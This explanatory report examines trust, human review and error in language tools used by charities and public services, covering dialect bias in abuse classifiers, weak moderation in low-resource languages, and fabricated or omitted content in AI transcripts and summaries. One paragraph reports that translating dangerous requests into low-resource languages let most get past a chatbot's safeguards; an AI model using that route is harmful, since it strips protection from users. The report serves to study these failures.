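# Trust, human review and robustness in language technology used on social problems

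## What these systems do and what trusting them means

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. An NLP system is software that classifies, transcribes, translates, summarises or generates language. The best-known recent examples are the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Charities, councils and government departments now use NLP systems in work on debt, benefits, displacement and suicide risk. The software rarely settles a case alone, and a practitioner, such as a social worker, debt adviser or crisis counsellor, usually reads its output and acts on it. The consequences fall on the affected people, meaning those whose words went into the system or whose treatment depends on its output. They may never see the software. The deployer, which is the public body, charity or company that uses the system, is responsible for it.

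### Four uses

Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, uses software to move the texters who seem most at risk to the front of its queue. The software gives the text of each message a score or label, and counsellors take conversations in order of score. If a score is too low, a texter in danger waits behind people who are not. Researchers have also studied the charity's stored conversations. *NLP for Social Good* (Karamolegkou, Borah and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, lists a 2023 study by Chew and colleagues on detecting firearm injury or violence in them.

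Tools that transcribe and summarise conversations save practitioners from writing them up. The Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters* describes a tool for debt advisers that turns an advice conversation into a plain-English letter listing the client's next steps in order of priority. If the conversation is spoken, software must first transcribe it, and a word transcribed wrongly can carry over into everything written afterwards. The client acts on the letter the adviser sends, and could miss a payment if a step is wrong. Across two pilots, the tool drafted over 500 letters. Advisers could send more than 45% of them unchanged, and a further 47% needed at most two or three minutes of editing. These are the charity's own figures, and they measure how much advisers changed the letters, not how many mistakes the letters contained. A letter with an error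 the adviser overlooked would count as ready to send.

GhanaNLP, a group that builds software for Ghanaian languages, offers a translation app called Khaya. A nurse could type a question in English and show it to a patient in Twi, and both would rely on the translation. The debt adviser can check the letter against her memory of the conversation, but if the nurse reads no Twi and the patient reads no English, neither can tell when the translation has changed the question's meaning. The patient bears most of the harm from such an error.

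The Incubator for AI, a team inside the UK government, developed Caddy with Citizens Advice, a network of charities that gives free advice on benefits, housing and debt. SCVO's *Building Caddy* (2025) describes how a client talks to an adviser, the adviser asks Caddy a question, and Caddy drafts a response from trusted sources such as GOV.UK and AdviserNet, Citizens Advice's own reference material. A supervisor then reviews, edits and approves the draft, according to an account from Stanford Law School. The adviser sees the response only after it has been through the supervisor, according to *Introducing Caddy*, the developers' own description. If a wrong answer gets through, the client may lose a payment she was entitled to.

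GOV.UK Chat, the UK government's assistant for questions about public services, does a similar job but answers members of the public directly, without an adviser. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of users found the 2023 prototype useful, but that the same tests showed its accuracy and safety needed work. People can find an answer useful without being able to tell that it is wrong.

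### Counting errors

Accuracy, the share of all cases a system gets right, is a poor guide when the cases it looks for are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 messages to a crisis line come from people in immediate danger, and the software flags 80 of those and 198 of the rest.

| Measure | What it counts | Here |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Share of true cases that the system flags | 80 of 100, or 80% |
| Precision | Share of flagged cases that are true | 80 of 278, or 29% |
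| False positive rate | Share of harmless cases that the system wrongly flags | 198 of 9,900, or 2% |

The software is almost 98% accurate, but software that never flagged anything would reach 99%. Although its false positive rate is only 2%, seven in ten of the alarms that a counsellor opens are false. This is why researchers looking for rare events such as violence mostly report precision and recall, as Karamolegkou and colleagues found. Low recall hurts the texters whom the software misses, while low precision wastes counsellors' time and makes everybody wait longer.

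Errors in drafted text are harder to count cleanly. A reader has to compare the output with the source and look for fabrication (content that is not in the source) and omission (source content that is missing from the output). GOV.UK Chat's developers set themselves six criteria, including groundedness, which means that a response keeps strictly to the official material that the software retrieved.

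Any such figure holds for the data it was measured on. A system is robust if it still performs acceptably when the language, users, setting or time differ from those it was built on. A flagging tool tuned on adults' messages may do worse on teenagers' slang, even if the software hasn't changed.

### Trust

*Ties of Trust* (Paraschou, Karamanidis and colleagues, 2025) notes that many models of trust in AI borrow from a theory of trust between people at work. Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995), in *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, define trust as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party". The person who trusts expects the other to do something that matters to her, and is willing to depend on it whether or not she can monitor or control the other. On this account, people can cooperate without being vulnerable, but they trust only when they have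 something to lose. For example, if a manager would punish any betrayal, an employee can work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts. Predictability is not enough for trust either, since employees will not volunteer bad news to a boss who predictably punishes whoever brings it.

Mayer and colleagues trace trust to three judgements about the other party, together with the trusting person's general readiness to trust:

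- Ability is competence in a particular domain. A brilliant analyst may be the wrong person to send to an important client.
- Benevolence is the belief that the other wishes one well, apart from any profit in it.
- Integrity is the belief that the other keeps to principles one finds acceptable.

Ability, benevolence and integrity can vary separately, and a perceived lack of any one can undermine trust. Mayer and colleagues expect integrity to matter most early in a relationship, when people know little about each other's goodwill, and benevolence to matter more as the relationship develops.

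The theory assumes that the trusted party seems to act by its own will, so it doesn't fit software well. A summarising tool has no intentions towards anyone. In practice, people can judge the tool's ability, but they have to judge the benevolence and integrity of the organisation that deploys it. This includes whether a council bought the tool to give social workers more time with families or to cut posts, and whether the council keeps its promises about recordings.

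*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and Goldberg, 2020) keeps the vulnerability but replaces goodwill with a "contract", an explicit or implicit statement of what the system will do. The contract might be to produce correct output, perform equally well across racial groups or protect privacy. A person trusts a system to keep a contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. The system is trustworthy with respect to that contract if it can in fact keep it. Because people can trust a system that isn't trustworthy or fail to trust one that is, the paper adds the condition that trust is warranted only if the system's trustworthiness causes it.

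That condition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how far people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and then measure trust again. The more people's trust moves with the change, the more of it was warranted. If people trust a tool because its interface is polished, making its predictions worse will not change their trust. Jacovi and Miller cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. Caddy's first results, from over 1,000 calls, should be read with this in mind. In UKAuthority's *i.AI to extend use of Caddy customer service AI assistant*, a member of the development team rates the quality of the answers highly and says that they seem to improve advisers' confidence. The gain in confidence is worth having if it depends on that quality, but higher confidence alone doesn't show that it does.

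To trust a system's correctness, a user also needs to be able to tell which outputs are likely to be right, and an average score does not show this. Jacovi and Miller imagine a classifier that is right half the time, no better than chance, but whose errors follow a pattern that an explanation reveals. A user who knows the pattern can tell which outputs to believe.

### Two cases

A social worker uses a tool that writes up home visits. It leaves out things that parents said, but the prose is fluent and she trusts it. This counts as trust under the definition of Mayer and colleagues, because she judges the tool able and is willing to depend on it. Their theory explains trust by what she perceives, so it is still trust even if she is mistaken. Under Jacovi and Miller's definition, her trust is unwarranted, because the contract is that the record contains what mattered in the visit, and the tool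 cannot fulfil it. Neither definition quite covers the family. The social worker risks a reprimand, while the parents may face a decision about their child based on a faulty record, without having been asked whether they were willing to be vulnerable.

A refugee might refuse to speak through a translation app that would translate his words accurately. If the contract is accurate translation, his distrust is unwarranted, because no failing of the app causes it. But he may have a different contract in mind, that what he says will not reach the government he fled. If the deployer stores recordings carelessly, distrust in that contract is warranted however good the translation is. In the terms of Mayer and colleagues, he may accept the app's ability but doubt the benevolence or integrity of the people behind it. Better accuracy scores would not address that doubt. A deployer who finds "low trust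 in the system" has therefore learnt little until it knows which contract people doubt.

The refugee may still use the app because there is no interpreter. He relies on it without trusting it, which fits the point by Mayer and colleagues that a lack of alternatives can produce cooperation without trust. Reliance means acting on the output. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) gives the example of a physician who relies on a medical system by accepting its predictions. Jacovi and Miller use "reliance" differently, for trust in automation to which the user attributes no intent, but the behavioural sense is more useful here because an observer can see whether someone acts on the output. Over-reliance means following wrong outputs, under-reliance means rejecting right ones, and appropriate reliance means following the output when it is right and overriding it when it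 is wrong. Researchers have to measure reliance separately because they cannot tell from stated trust which of these a practitioner is doing.

Clients' misplaced trust in language models also affects practitioners. Citizens Advice, responding to the *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services*, reports that more and more consumers trust these models for financial advice. It has seen such advice cite fictional cases, and its advisers struggle with clients who do not believe them.

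### Where a person stands in the loop

Deployers often answer worries about trust by promising that a human is involved, a promise that covers at least four different jobs.

People may label the data a system learns from, for example by deciding which of several thousand old messages count as threats. Their judgement shapes every later output, but they never see the cases to which the system is applied. Experts also disagree about labels, especially when the language is coded or the topic is politically sensitive.

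A person may instead approve each output before it is used, as Caddy's supervisors do. Only this arrangement has a human in the loop in the strict sense. It takes a reviewer's time on every case, and it protects the client only from errors the reviewer notices.

Some systems abstain, meaning they decline to answer and pass the case to a person. A benefits assistant might answer a question about opening hours but refer one about a disputed overpayment to staff. This saves a lot of staff time if most cases are simple, but nobody reviews the cases that the software wrongly treats as simple.

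Finally, staff can audit outputs afterwards. The team behind GOV.UK Chat reviewed and scored 419 conversations and 1,084 question-and-answer pairs, according to *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat, an AI assistant for government* (2026). An audit can improve the next version, but it comes too late for anyone who has already acted on a bad answer.

Mentioning human review seems to raise trust. Paraschou and colleagues had 29 people in Greece use a tool in which ChatGPT analysed political speeches. They told 15 of them that humans had validated one of the charts, and told the other 14 that ChatGPT had produced it alone. From the study as a whole, they concluded that human-in-the-loop features enhanced trust. Three quarters of the participants were university students and the subject was politics, so the result may not apply to a benefits office. But it suggests that deployers may be tempted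 to announce human review because doing so can win trust whether or not the reviewer catches anything. By Jacovi and Miller's test, such trust is warranted only to the extent that the review improves the output.

### Which social problems attract research

Published research covers these uses very unevenly. Karamolegkou and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to classify 47,078 papers published between 2019 and 2024 in the ACL Anthology, the main archive of NLP research. The model used each paper's title and, if available, its abstract to decide which of nine social domains it belonged to, if any. Papers could belong to more than one domain, and 76.5% were assigned at least one. The model assigned around 19,000 papers to inclusion and inequalities, around 15,000 to AI harms, nearly 14,000 to education and about 5,400 to healthcare. Peacebuilding and poverty had about 1,000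 each, and environmental protection had fewer than 400.

The overall share is on the high side because the instructions defined the AI harms domain broadly, as building responsible AI through transparency, accountability and fairness. A technical paper on how a model reaches its outputs could therefore qualify without addressing a social problem. An earlier keyword count by Fortuna and colleagues (2021) found that under 10% of papers were explicitly social good work. The ranking of the domains is more believable than the total because the gaps between them are so wide.

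Poverty is the research gap that matters most for the tools described above, since Caddy and the debt letters serve people short of money. Karamolegkou and colleagues cite a 2024 review that found only 20 NLP papers dealing with socio-economic status at all. People rarely state their income in text, so most of these studies infer it from proxies such as average income or education, and few release their data. A charity that wants to know how a summarising tool treats clients in arrears will find little research and has to rely on its own pilots. Peacebuilding, which includes monitoring human rights abuses, presents other difficulties. Threats are often expressed in euphemism or code, a wrong label can expose an activist, and the available data are scattered across dialects and languages that NLP systems handle poorly.

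## Dialects and languages the systems handle badly

NLP systems make more mistakes with some people's language than with others'. Software may label ordinary messages in a dialect (a variety of a language with its own words and grammar) as abusive, and miss abuse aimed at the dialect's speakers. In languages with little digital text, it may fail to detect harm at all. Researchers have measured these problems mainly in software that looks for hate speech on social media. Developers use much the same methods to build tools that sort messages sent to charities and councils, so those tools can have the same problems.

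### How unequal error arises

Abuse is rare, so developers often collect texts by searching for keywords. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used Twitter dataset whose makers had started from 1,000 terms in an online database of hate speech. Of its 24,783 tweets, 77% were labelled "offensive". If a community uses one of the search terms affectionately, a dataset collected this way will contain many of that community's messages with the word and few without it.

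The people who then label the texts are often online workers who are paid by the piece and know nothing about the writer. Sap and colleagues studied labels on tweets in African American English (AAE), a dialect common among African Americans. *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) reports that people who do not speak AAE are over-represented among workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a large marketplace for such tasks. Labellers' beliefs also matter. *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021) found that when Perspective, a popular tool for detecting toxic language, scored anti-Black language, its scores were closer to the ratings of people who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs.

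A toxicity classifier learns which word forms tend to go with which label. In African American English, "I saw his ass yesterday" can mean "I saw him yesterday". Sap and colleagues show that the classifier Perspective gave the first sentence a toxicity score of 95% and the second 6%. The word "ass" had appeared in enough abusive text to raise the score of a harmless sentence.

The deployer chooses a threshold, the score above which the software flags a message. If harmless messages in one dialect get higher scores on average, the software will flag more of them at the same threshold.

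Suppose a housing charity uses a classifier to hold back abusive messages until a manager has read them. The charity receives 10,000 messages, a tenth of them in a minority dialect, and 5% of the messages in each dialect are abusive.

| | Majority dialect | Minority dialect | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive messages flagged | 360 of 450 | 40 of 50 | 400 of 500 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 171 of 8,550 | 190 of 950 | 361 of 9,500 |
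| False positive rate | 2% | 20% | 3.8% |
| Accuracy | 97.1% | 80% | 95.4% |

The charity could truthfully report 95% accuracy and a false positive rate under 4%. Yet harmless messages in the minority dialect are ten times as likely to be held in the manager's queue as those in the majority dialect, and they make up more than half of the harmless messages there. Nobody would notice this unless the charity counted the two dialects separately.

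### African American English

Sap and colleagues found this pattern in real data. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a model built on 60 million geolocated tweets and US census data. In the dataset described above, the more a tweet's wording resembled AAE, the more likely it was to carry the "offensive" label (a correlation of 0.42). They then trained a classifier on the data. Among tweets without that label, it wrongly classified 46.3% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English (wording typical of white users).

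The same classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on white-aligned English (87.5%). It can have high accuracy on AAE despite a high rate of false positives because few AAE tweets in the test data lacked the offensive label. The figures imply that at most about an eighth did. If labellers mark nearly everything in a dialect as offensive, a classifier that does the same will score well.

A second dataset gave a smaller but similar gap, with false positive rates of 26.0% and 4.5% for the label "abusive". On separate tweets from people who had reported their race, the classifiers labelled African American authors' tweets offensive or abusive 1.5 times as often as white authors' tweets. Reading this as bias assumes, as Sap and colleagues acknowledge, that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*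 (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) reports the same direction of error in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, so the result doesn't depend on one team's labels.

Large language models raise a further problem because people ask them to judge the writer as well as the message. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from sociolinguistics in which listeners hear the same content in two dialects and rate the speakers. They tested 12 versions of five language models on 2,019 tweets in African American English paired with translations into standardised American English, and on 2,000 unpaired tweets in each dialect. They typically showed a model a tweet and asked what a person who says this tends to be like, without mentioning race. Any difference in the models'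 answers to the paired texts therefore had to come from the dialect.

The models associated AAE with adjectives such as "lazy", "dirty" and "ignorant", and matched its speakers to less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where a tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction 68.7% of the time for AAE and 62.1% for standardised English. For a person who had committed first-degree murder, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for AAE and 22.8% for standardised English. These figures show that dialect can shift a model's judgement of a person, which matters if a caseworker asks a model how credible or urgent a client's message seems. They do not predict real sentences, because no court decides on a tweet alone.

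Hofmann and colleagues also tested whether increasing a model's size or training it on human feedback would reduce the prejudice. Larger models understood AAE better but showed stronger hidden prejudice. Training on human feedback, in which developers adjust a model based on people's ratings of its answers, made GPT-3.5 more positive than its predecessor when a prompt mentioned African Americans openly, but did not significantly change its associations with the dialect. A deployer that only asks a model direct questions about race could therefore wrongly conclude that the prejudice is gone.

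Both studies tested models that are now out of date. Sap and colleagues used a small classifier of a kind that modern language models have overtaken, and the newest model in the 2024 study was a 2023 version of GPT-4. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives some indication of what has changed. It reports how five openly available systems performed on HateCheck, a set of short test cases that each check one ability. The English cases include slurs that the targeted group has reclaimed and uses in solidarity. The four models that HateCheck's makers tested in 2021 got only about 18% to 40% of these harmless uses right. A small moderation model from 2025 still flagged 52% of them, so it got 48% right, which is better but still poor for ordinary speech within a community. The test compares languages, not dialects of English, so it cannot show how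 much of the penalty on AAE remains.

### Languages with little training data

A low-resource language has too little good text for training NLP systems, however many people speak it. Tamil, for example, is low-resource despite having about 80 million speakers. *Content Moderation in the Global South* (Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur, 2025) reports that English accounts for about 64% of websites, although only 16% of the world's population speaks it.

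Developers can extend a system's coverage by translating English training data, and those behind newer moderation models claim to cover dozens of languages on this basis. Sabadin and colleagues tested this coverage in 11 languages, using cases that native speakers had written or checked. These included harmless cases that looked like hate, such as ones that quoted a hateful remark to criticise it, and hateful cases that contained no slurs or swear words. The table gives results for Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a "guard model" that screens what people ask other language models. The last column is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen hateful case above a randomly chosen harmless one, where random guessing would get 0.5.

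| Language | Harmless cases flagged | Hateful cases missed | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 26.2% | 8.6% | 0.84 |
| Spanish | 30.5% | 9.3% | 0.81 |
| German | 31.0% | 15.9% | 0.78 |
| Arabic | 28.7% | 63.4% | 0.59 |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 19.9% | 77.1% | 0.54 |

The model detects hardly any of the hate in Hindi messages, so a deployer who looked only at false positives would wrongly conclude that it serves Hindi speakers best. A plain list of offensive words gave an even more misleading result in Arabic. It matched almost nothing, so it flagged only 4.3% of the harmless cases but missed every hateful one.

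Better models improved results in most languages but made little or no difference in Arabic and Hindi. Between the small and large versions of Qwen3Guard, the average ranking score across the other nine languages rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The score for Arabic rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and the score for Hindi stayed at 0.54. Another guard model, PolyGuard, did no better in either language, although its developers had trained it on both.

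The absolute error rates should be read with caution. Sabadin and colleagues chose difficult cases, so everyday messages should produce fewer mistakes, and the guard models were doing a slightly different job from the one they were built for. Two of the three authors also work for a company that makes safety software. But the comparison between languages uses the same systems and the same kinds of case, and the gap between missing 9% and missing 77% is far too large to be due to chance.

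Chatbot safeguards have also been weaker in low-resource languages. Sabadin and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which translating dangerous requests into these languages raised the rate at which they got past one model's safeguards from under 1% to 79%. A 2024 study found that prompts in such languages were about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in well-resourced ones, even when users weren't trying to get it. Someone who asks for help in a low-resource language may therefore get less protection than someone who asks in English.

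### Moderation in Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua

Elswah and colleagues at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group, spent 18 months studying how social media companies moderate content in four low-resource languages or dialect groups: Maghrebi Arabic, spoken in North Africa; Kiswahili (Swahili); Tamil; and Quechua, a family of indigenous languages of the Andes. They interviewed users, moderators, company staff and language researchers, and surveyed 562 frequent social media users.

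The training data often differed from what people write. Tamil has a formal written form and a spoken one. Much of the available text comes from government documents or classical literature, but online, people type spoken Tamil in Latin letters and mix it with English. Young Kiswahili speakers use Sheng, a variety whose vocabulary changes quickly. Quechua is mainly a spoken language, and people spell the same word in different ways even within one dialect.

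Human moderators did not necessarily make up for the systems' weaknesses, because companies tended to treat each language as uniform. A Tunisian moderator might have to judge posts from the Gulf, in a dialect she knew less well. Most moderators of Kiswahili were Kenyan, although Tanzania has more speakers. Moderators told the researchers that they had to review 700 to 1,000 items a day, which leaves little time to work out an unfamiliar phrase. Former moderators of Quechua, who worked from policies in Spanish, said that harmful posts stayed up when the terms had no Spanish equivalent.

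Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has faced the most detailed outside review of such errors in Arabic. *Human Rights Due Diligence of Meta's Impacts in Israel and Palestine* (Allison-Hope, Vaughan and Andersen, 2022), which Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR, examined the company's conduct during the crisis of May 2021. BSR found that Meta had enforced its rules too heavily on Arabic content and too lightly on Hebrew, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta showed bias when moderating Israel-Palestine conflict, says new report* (2022). Arabic posts may not have reached reviewers who understood their dialect, according to a passage that The Intercept (2022) quotes.

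People can confuse word forms just as classifiers do. A worker at one of Meta's contractors put #AlAqsa on a list of blocked hashtags because the name appears in that of an armed group, the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade. Al-Aqsa is also one of the holiest mosques in Islam, and the block hid posts about it from search results. Free Speech Project's *Report finds Facebook censored Free Speech rights of Palestinian users* describes the incident and notes that BSR found several instances of unintentional bias but no intentional bias. In response to BSR's 21 recommendations, Meta committed to ten in full and four in part, declined one and was still assessing six.

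### Translation and the asylum interview

Machine translation can hide a language problem from the person who is supposed to catch it. One company told Elswah and colleagues that it sometimes machine-translated Quechua posts into Spanish for review. In the Tamil study, moderators had to judge posts machine-translated into English without knowing which language they were written in. If they didn't know that a strange or hostile phrase came from the translation, they would naturally blame the writer.

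The same thing could happen in an asylum interview, with much more at stake. An applicant might say in his dialect that the police arrested his mother's brother, and the software might write "my brother". If a human interpreter translated the word correctly months later, the applicant would seem to have changed his story. Like the nurse and patient using Khaya, neither he nor the caseworker could tell that the first translation was wrong. If the software handles the dialect badly, the same error may appear in the files of many applicants from his region. Accents create a similar risk earlier, when software transcribes speech.

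An agency can't use evidence from moderation to estimate how often this happens in asylum interviews, because public posts are short and informal, while an interview may last for hours and depend on dates, family relations and place names. The agency would need to have fluent speakers check samples of its own interviews, separately for each dialect.

### Why the same people lose trust

People may forgive an occasional mistake, but errors that follow a dialect affect the same people repeatedly. Suppose the housing charity suspends anybody whose messages it has held back three times, without checking whether they were abusive. A tenant who writes 20 harmless messages has less than a 1% chance of suspension in the majority dialect and a 79% chance in the minority dialect. These figures assume that each message carries the same independent risk. In practice, errors are tied to particular words,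 so the risk could be even higher for a tenant who uses one of those words all the time.

In May 2021, users whose posts Meta wrongly removed also received what BSR called "false" strikes, which reduced how many people saw their other posts. These users could not easily tell why their audience had shrunk.

A single mistake casts doubt on the software's ability, but if mistakes keep happening to one community, people may also doubt the benevolence and integrity of the organisation behind the software. Mayer and colleagues base trust on judgements of all three. 58% of Tamil users told Elswah and colleagues that a platform had removed or restricted their content, and about two thirds of those affected thought the aim was to silence them. Only 22% of Kiswahili users had experienced removals, and they mostly thought the reason was that they had broken the rules.

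However, the number of removals alone does not explain trust. Iyer (2025) summarises the group's earlier studies as finding that inaccurate moderation led to a loss of trust, but the survey shows a less consistent pattern. About 42% of Quechua users and 41% of Maghrebi Arabic users had experienced removals, yet more than 54% of the Quechua users trusted platforms with their content, while about 61% of the Maghrebi Arabic users did not. Elswah and colleagues connect the distrust in North Africa to restrictions on posts about the Gaza war, and suggest that some of the Quechua group post only in Spanish. Trust seems to depend on why people think errors happen as well as how often they happen.

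Distrust can then make the software perform worse. Users told the researchers that they changed spellings, replaced words with emojis or switched to Quechua to avoid automated moderation. Training data rarely contains these workarounds, so the systems handle them badly too.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to get better labels. Sap and colleagues asked workers to rate 1,351 tweets and told some of them about a tweet's likely dialect or its author's likely race. In 42.5% of ratings made without this information, workers judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone. The share fell to 33.1% when workers knew the dialect and 30.1% when they were also prompted to consider race. The effect is substantial for such a simple change, but it may partly reflect a wish not to seem prejudiced, and three quarters of the workers were white. The experiment also measured only the labels. Even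 perfect labels might not be enough, according to *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020), because a model can still exaggerate an incidental link between a dialect and abuse in its data. The paper proposes training classifiers to ignore signs of AAE.

Platforms can also hire people who know the language. JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform, assigns moderators to content in their own variety of Kiswahili and relies little on automation. Elswah and colleagues report that its users are largely satisfied, but it has only three million users, and their satisfaction doesn't measure how often moderators make mistakes. Native speakers also disagree. In the French test cases that Sabadin and colleagues used, individual annotators called 55% of the supposedly harmless cases hateful. Local knowledge helps people understand what a message means, but they may still differ over whether it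 is acceptable. Some communities therefore want control over their language data as well as jobs labelling it.

Separate thresholds for each dialect seem to be the most direct way to address unequal false positive rates, but they can let more abuse through. The housing charity could require a higher score before it holds back a message in the minority dialect. Suppose this cuts the false positive rate from 20% to 2%, so that the software holds back 19 harmless messages instead of 190. If recall also falls from 80% to 40%, the software will miss 30 of the 50 abusive messages instead of 10. Some of the missed messages may be aimed at other speakers of the dialect, who would then have less protection.

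How bad this trade-off is depends on how well the model separates abuse from harmless speech. Sabadin and colleagues also tested a toxicity classifier with a single threshold of 0.5. Its typical score for a harmless case was 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. It flagged 58% of the harmless Portuguese cases and missed 25% of the hateful ones, while in French it flagged 42% and missed 54%. Adjusting the threshold for each language would mostly exchange one kind of error for the other, because the classifier's ranking scores in the two languages were only 0.62 and 0.53.

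The deployer must also know which dialect a message is in. Software can estimate this, but the estimate is a poor guide to the writer's race. The dialect estimates in the study by Sap and colleagues correlated at only 0.21 with writers' self-reported race, and many African Americans write in AAE only sometimes or never. A charity that set thresholds by estimated dialect would apply the wrong threshold to some of its clients, and would have to explain to clients why it was guessing their dialect.

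Small pilots make it hard to tell whether any of this is needed. If a system has the same 10% error rate in ten dialects and the charity tests 100 messages in each, the best and worst measured rates will differ by about nine percentage points on average, purely by chance. Sabadin and colleagues calculate that a deployer needs about 200 cases per dialect to have an 80% chance of detecting a dialect in which the system does ten points worse than in the rest. The deployer needs that many harmless messages and that many abusive ones, and a local charity may not receive 200 abusive messages in a minority dialect in a year.

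## Invented, omitted and softened content in transcripts and summaries

Software that writes up conversations can get a word wrong, as translation apps do, but it can also add sentences nobody spoke or leave out the most important ones. Most of the evidence comes from medical tools called "ambient scribes", which record a consultation and draft the notes. About 40% of GPs in the UK have said they used them, according to the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences*. The Home Office's tools for asylum interviews and the social work tools studied by the Ada Lovelace Institute do similar work, so they could fail in similar ways.

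### From speech to case record

A conversation usually becomes a case record in five stages: audio, transcript, summary, template and official file. Some products merge several stages. NHS England's *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings* describes products that turn speech directly into structured notes and letters for staff to review. If a product keeps no transcript, staff can check the draft only against their memory.

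Transcription software can lose words before it tries to recognise them. Some tools use a voice activity detector, a small model that decides which parts of a recording contain speech, and discard the rest. Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on quiet speech in *Beyond Word Error Rate*. They used Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model, to transcribe 16 English messages whispered by one person. The word error rate (the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the correct text) was 10.1% without a detector and 51.4% when a detector first removed what it classified as silence.

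One speaker is a very small sample, but on recordings of 107 other people, four of the systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested lost between 7% and 31% of whispered words, while six others lost under 2%. A woman may lower her voice to tell a social worker about the partner in the next room. If the system drops those words, the transcript may not show a gap. Language settings can also cause omissions. With only English selected, three of the systems lost the other language in 86% to 99% of recordings that joined clips in two languages.

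The transcription model turns the remaining sound into words, and the software may also label who said what if several people are talking. A misheard word sometimes looks odd enough to notice, but an invented sentence or a wrong label is harder to spot because the text is still fluent.

A language model then condenses the transcript. It may leave out a remark or choose a milder word, and someone who reads only the summary cannot see the original.

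Next, the text has to fit the headings of a form, even if the conversation contained nothing that belongs under one of them. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) examined notes from three commercial scribes and found that two had recorded physical examinations for telephone consultations. In one call, the clinician said they would normally examine the patient at this point but couldn't, yet the note had a physical examination section that described a rash. The description came from the patient, but a later reader would take it for the clinician's observation.

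Practitioners change the wording again when they edit the drafts. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that clinicians replace some everyday expressions in AI-drafted notes with clinical terms.

Finally, the approved note goes into the official file. NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* requires staff to check a note before adding it to the record and makes them responsible for its accuracy. A colleague who opens the file a year later cannot tell which words came from the client, the software or the practitioner, and if the deployer has deleted the recording by then, nobody can find out.

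### Four kinds of error

Suppose a social worker visits Dana, who has a six-year-old son, Leo. Leo is at school, but Dana's mother, Ruth, is there. The transcript is accurate:

> Dana says, "I haven't slept properly since March. Some mornings I can't get up, so Leo misses school." Ruth says, "I drank heavily at her age, so I know what it's like." Dana says, "His dad came round twice last week and kicked the door."

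The software produces this summary:

> Dana reports some tiredness, which occasionally affects the school run. She has a history of heavy drinking. Leo appeared settled and well cared for.

| Error | In the conversation | In the summary |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Leo was not there, and nobody described him | Leo appeared settled and well cared for |
| Omission | Leo's father came twice and kicked the door | Nothing |
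| Wrong attribution | Ruth used to drink heavily | Dana has a history of heavy drinking |
| Change of tone | Dana has slept badly since March, and Leo misses school | Some tiredness, which occasionally affects the school run |

The social worker should notice the sentence about Leo, because she knows he was at school. The drinking is easier to miss because someone did mention it, and searching the transcript for "drank" would seem to confirm it. The softened sentence is about real problems, so she might accept it as a fair paraphrase. She can catch the missing threat only if she remembers it, because nothing in the summary points to it. Her manager, who was not at the visit, has little chance of spotting any of the four errors.

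The false history of drinking makes Dana look like a greater risk to her son, while leaving out the violence and softening the wording makes the family look safer than it is.

### Invented sentences in speech recognition

Whisper produces a transcript piece by piece, basing each piece partly on the text it has already produced. If the recording contains little speech, Whisper may continue with a likely sentence unrelated to the sound. *Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied how often this happened in 2023, using interviews with American English speakers, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke.

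The team cut the interviews into 13,140 segments of about a sentence each and ran them through Whisper twice, a few days or weeks apart. Because invented text tends to change between runs, they looked for segments where the two transcripts differed by several words and contained more words than the speaker had said, then checked these by hand. They confirmed inventions in 187 segments, or 1.4%. This is probably an undercount, because the method misses any invention that came out the same both times.

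The researchers judged 38% of the transcripts with invented text to be harmful. When one speaker described a fire crew rescuing a father and a cat, Whisper added a sentence about a "blood-soaked stroller". When another recalled insisting to his wife that nothing was wrong with him, Whisper added a mention of "quite a handicap". The researchers also counted a "Thank you for watching!" added after a line about Cinderella as harmful, because it misrepresents who is speaking. A caseworker would probably delete the thanks to the audience, but she might well believe that the client had mentioned a disability.

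Invented text appeared in 1.7% of segments from people with aphasia, compared with 1.2% for other speakers. Pauses seem to be part of the reason. Segments with a larger share of silence were more likely to produce invented text, and on average 41% of a recording from a speaker with aphasia contained no detectable speech, compared with 15% for the others. Koenecke and colleagues suggest that very elderly people and non-native speakers could face the same problem, though they did not test this. Clients who cry or struggle to describe an assault also leave long pauses, so their transcripts may be affected too.

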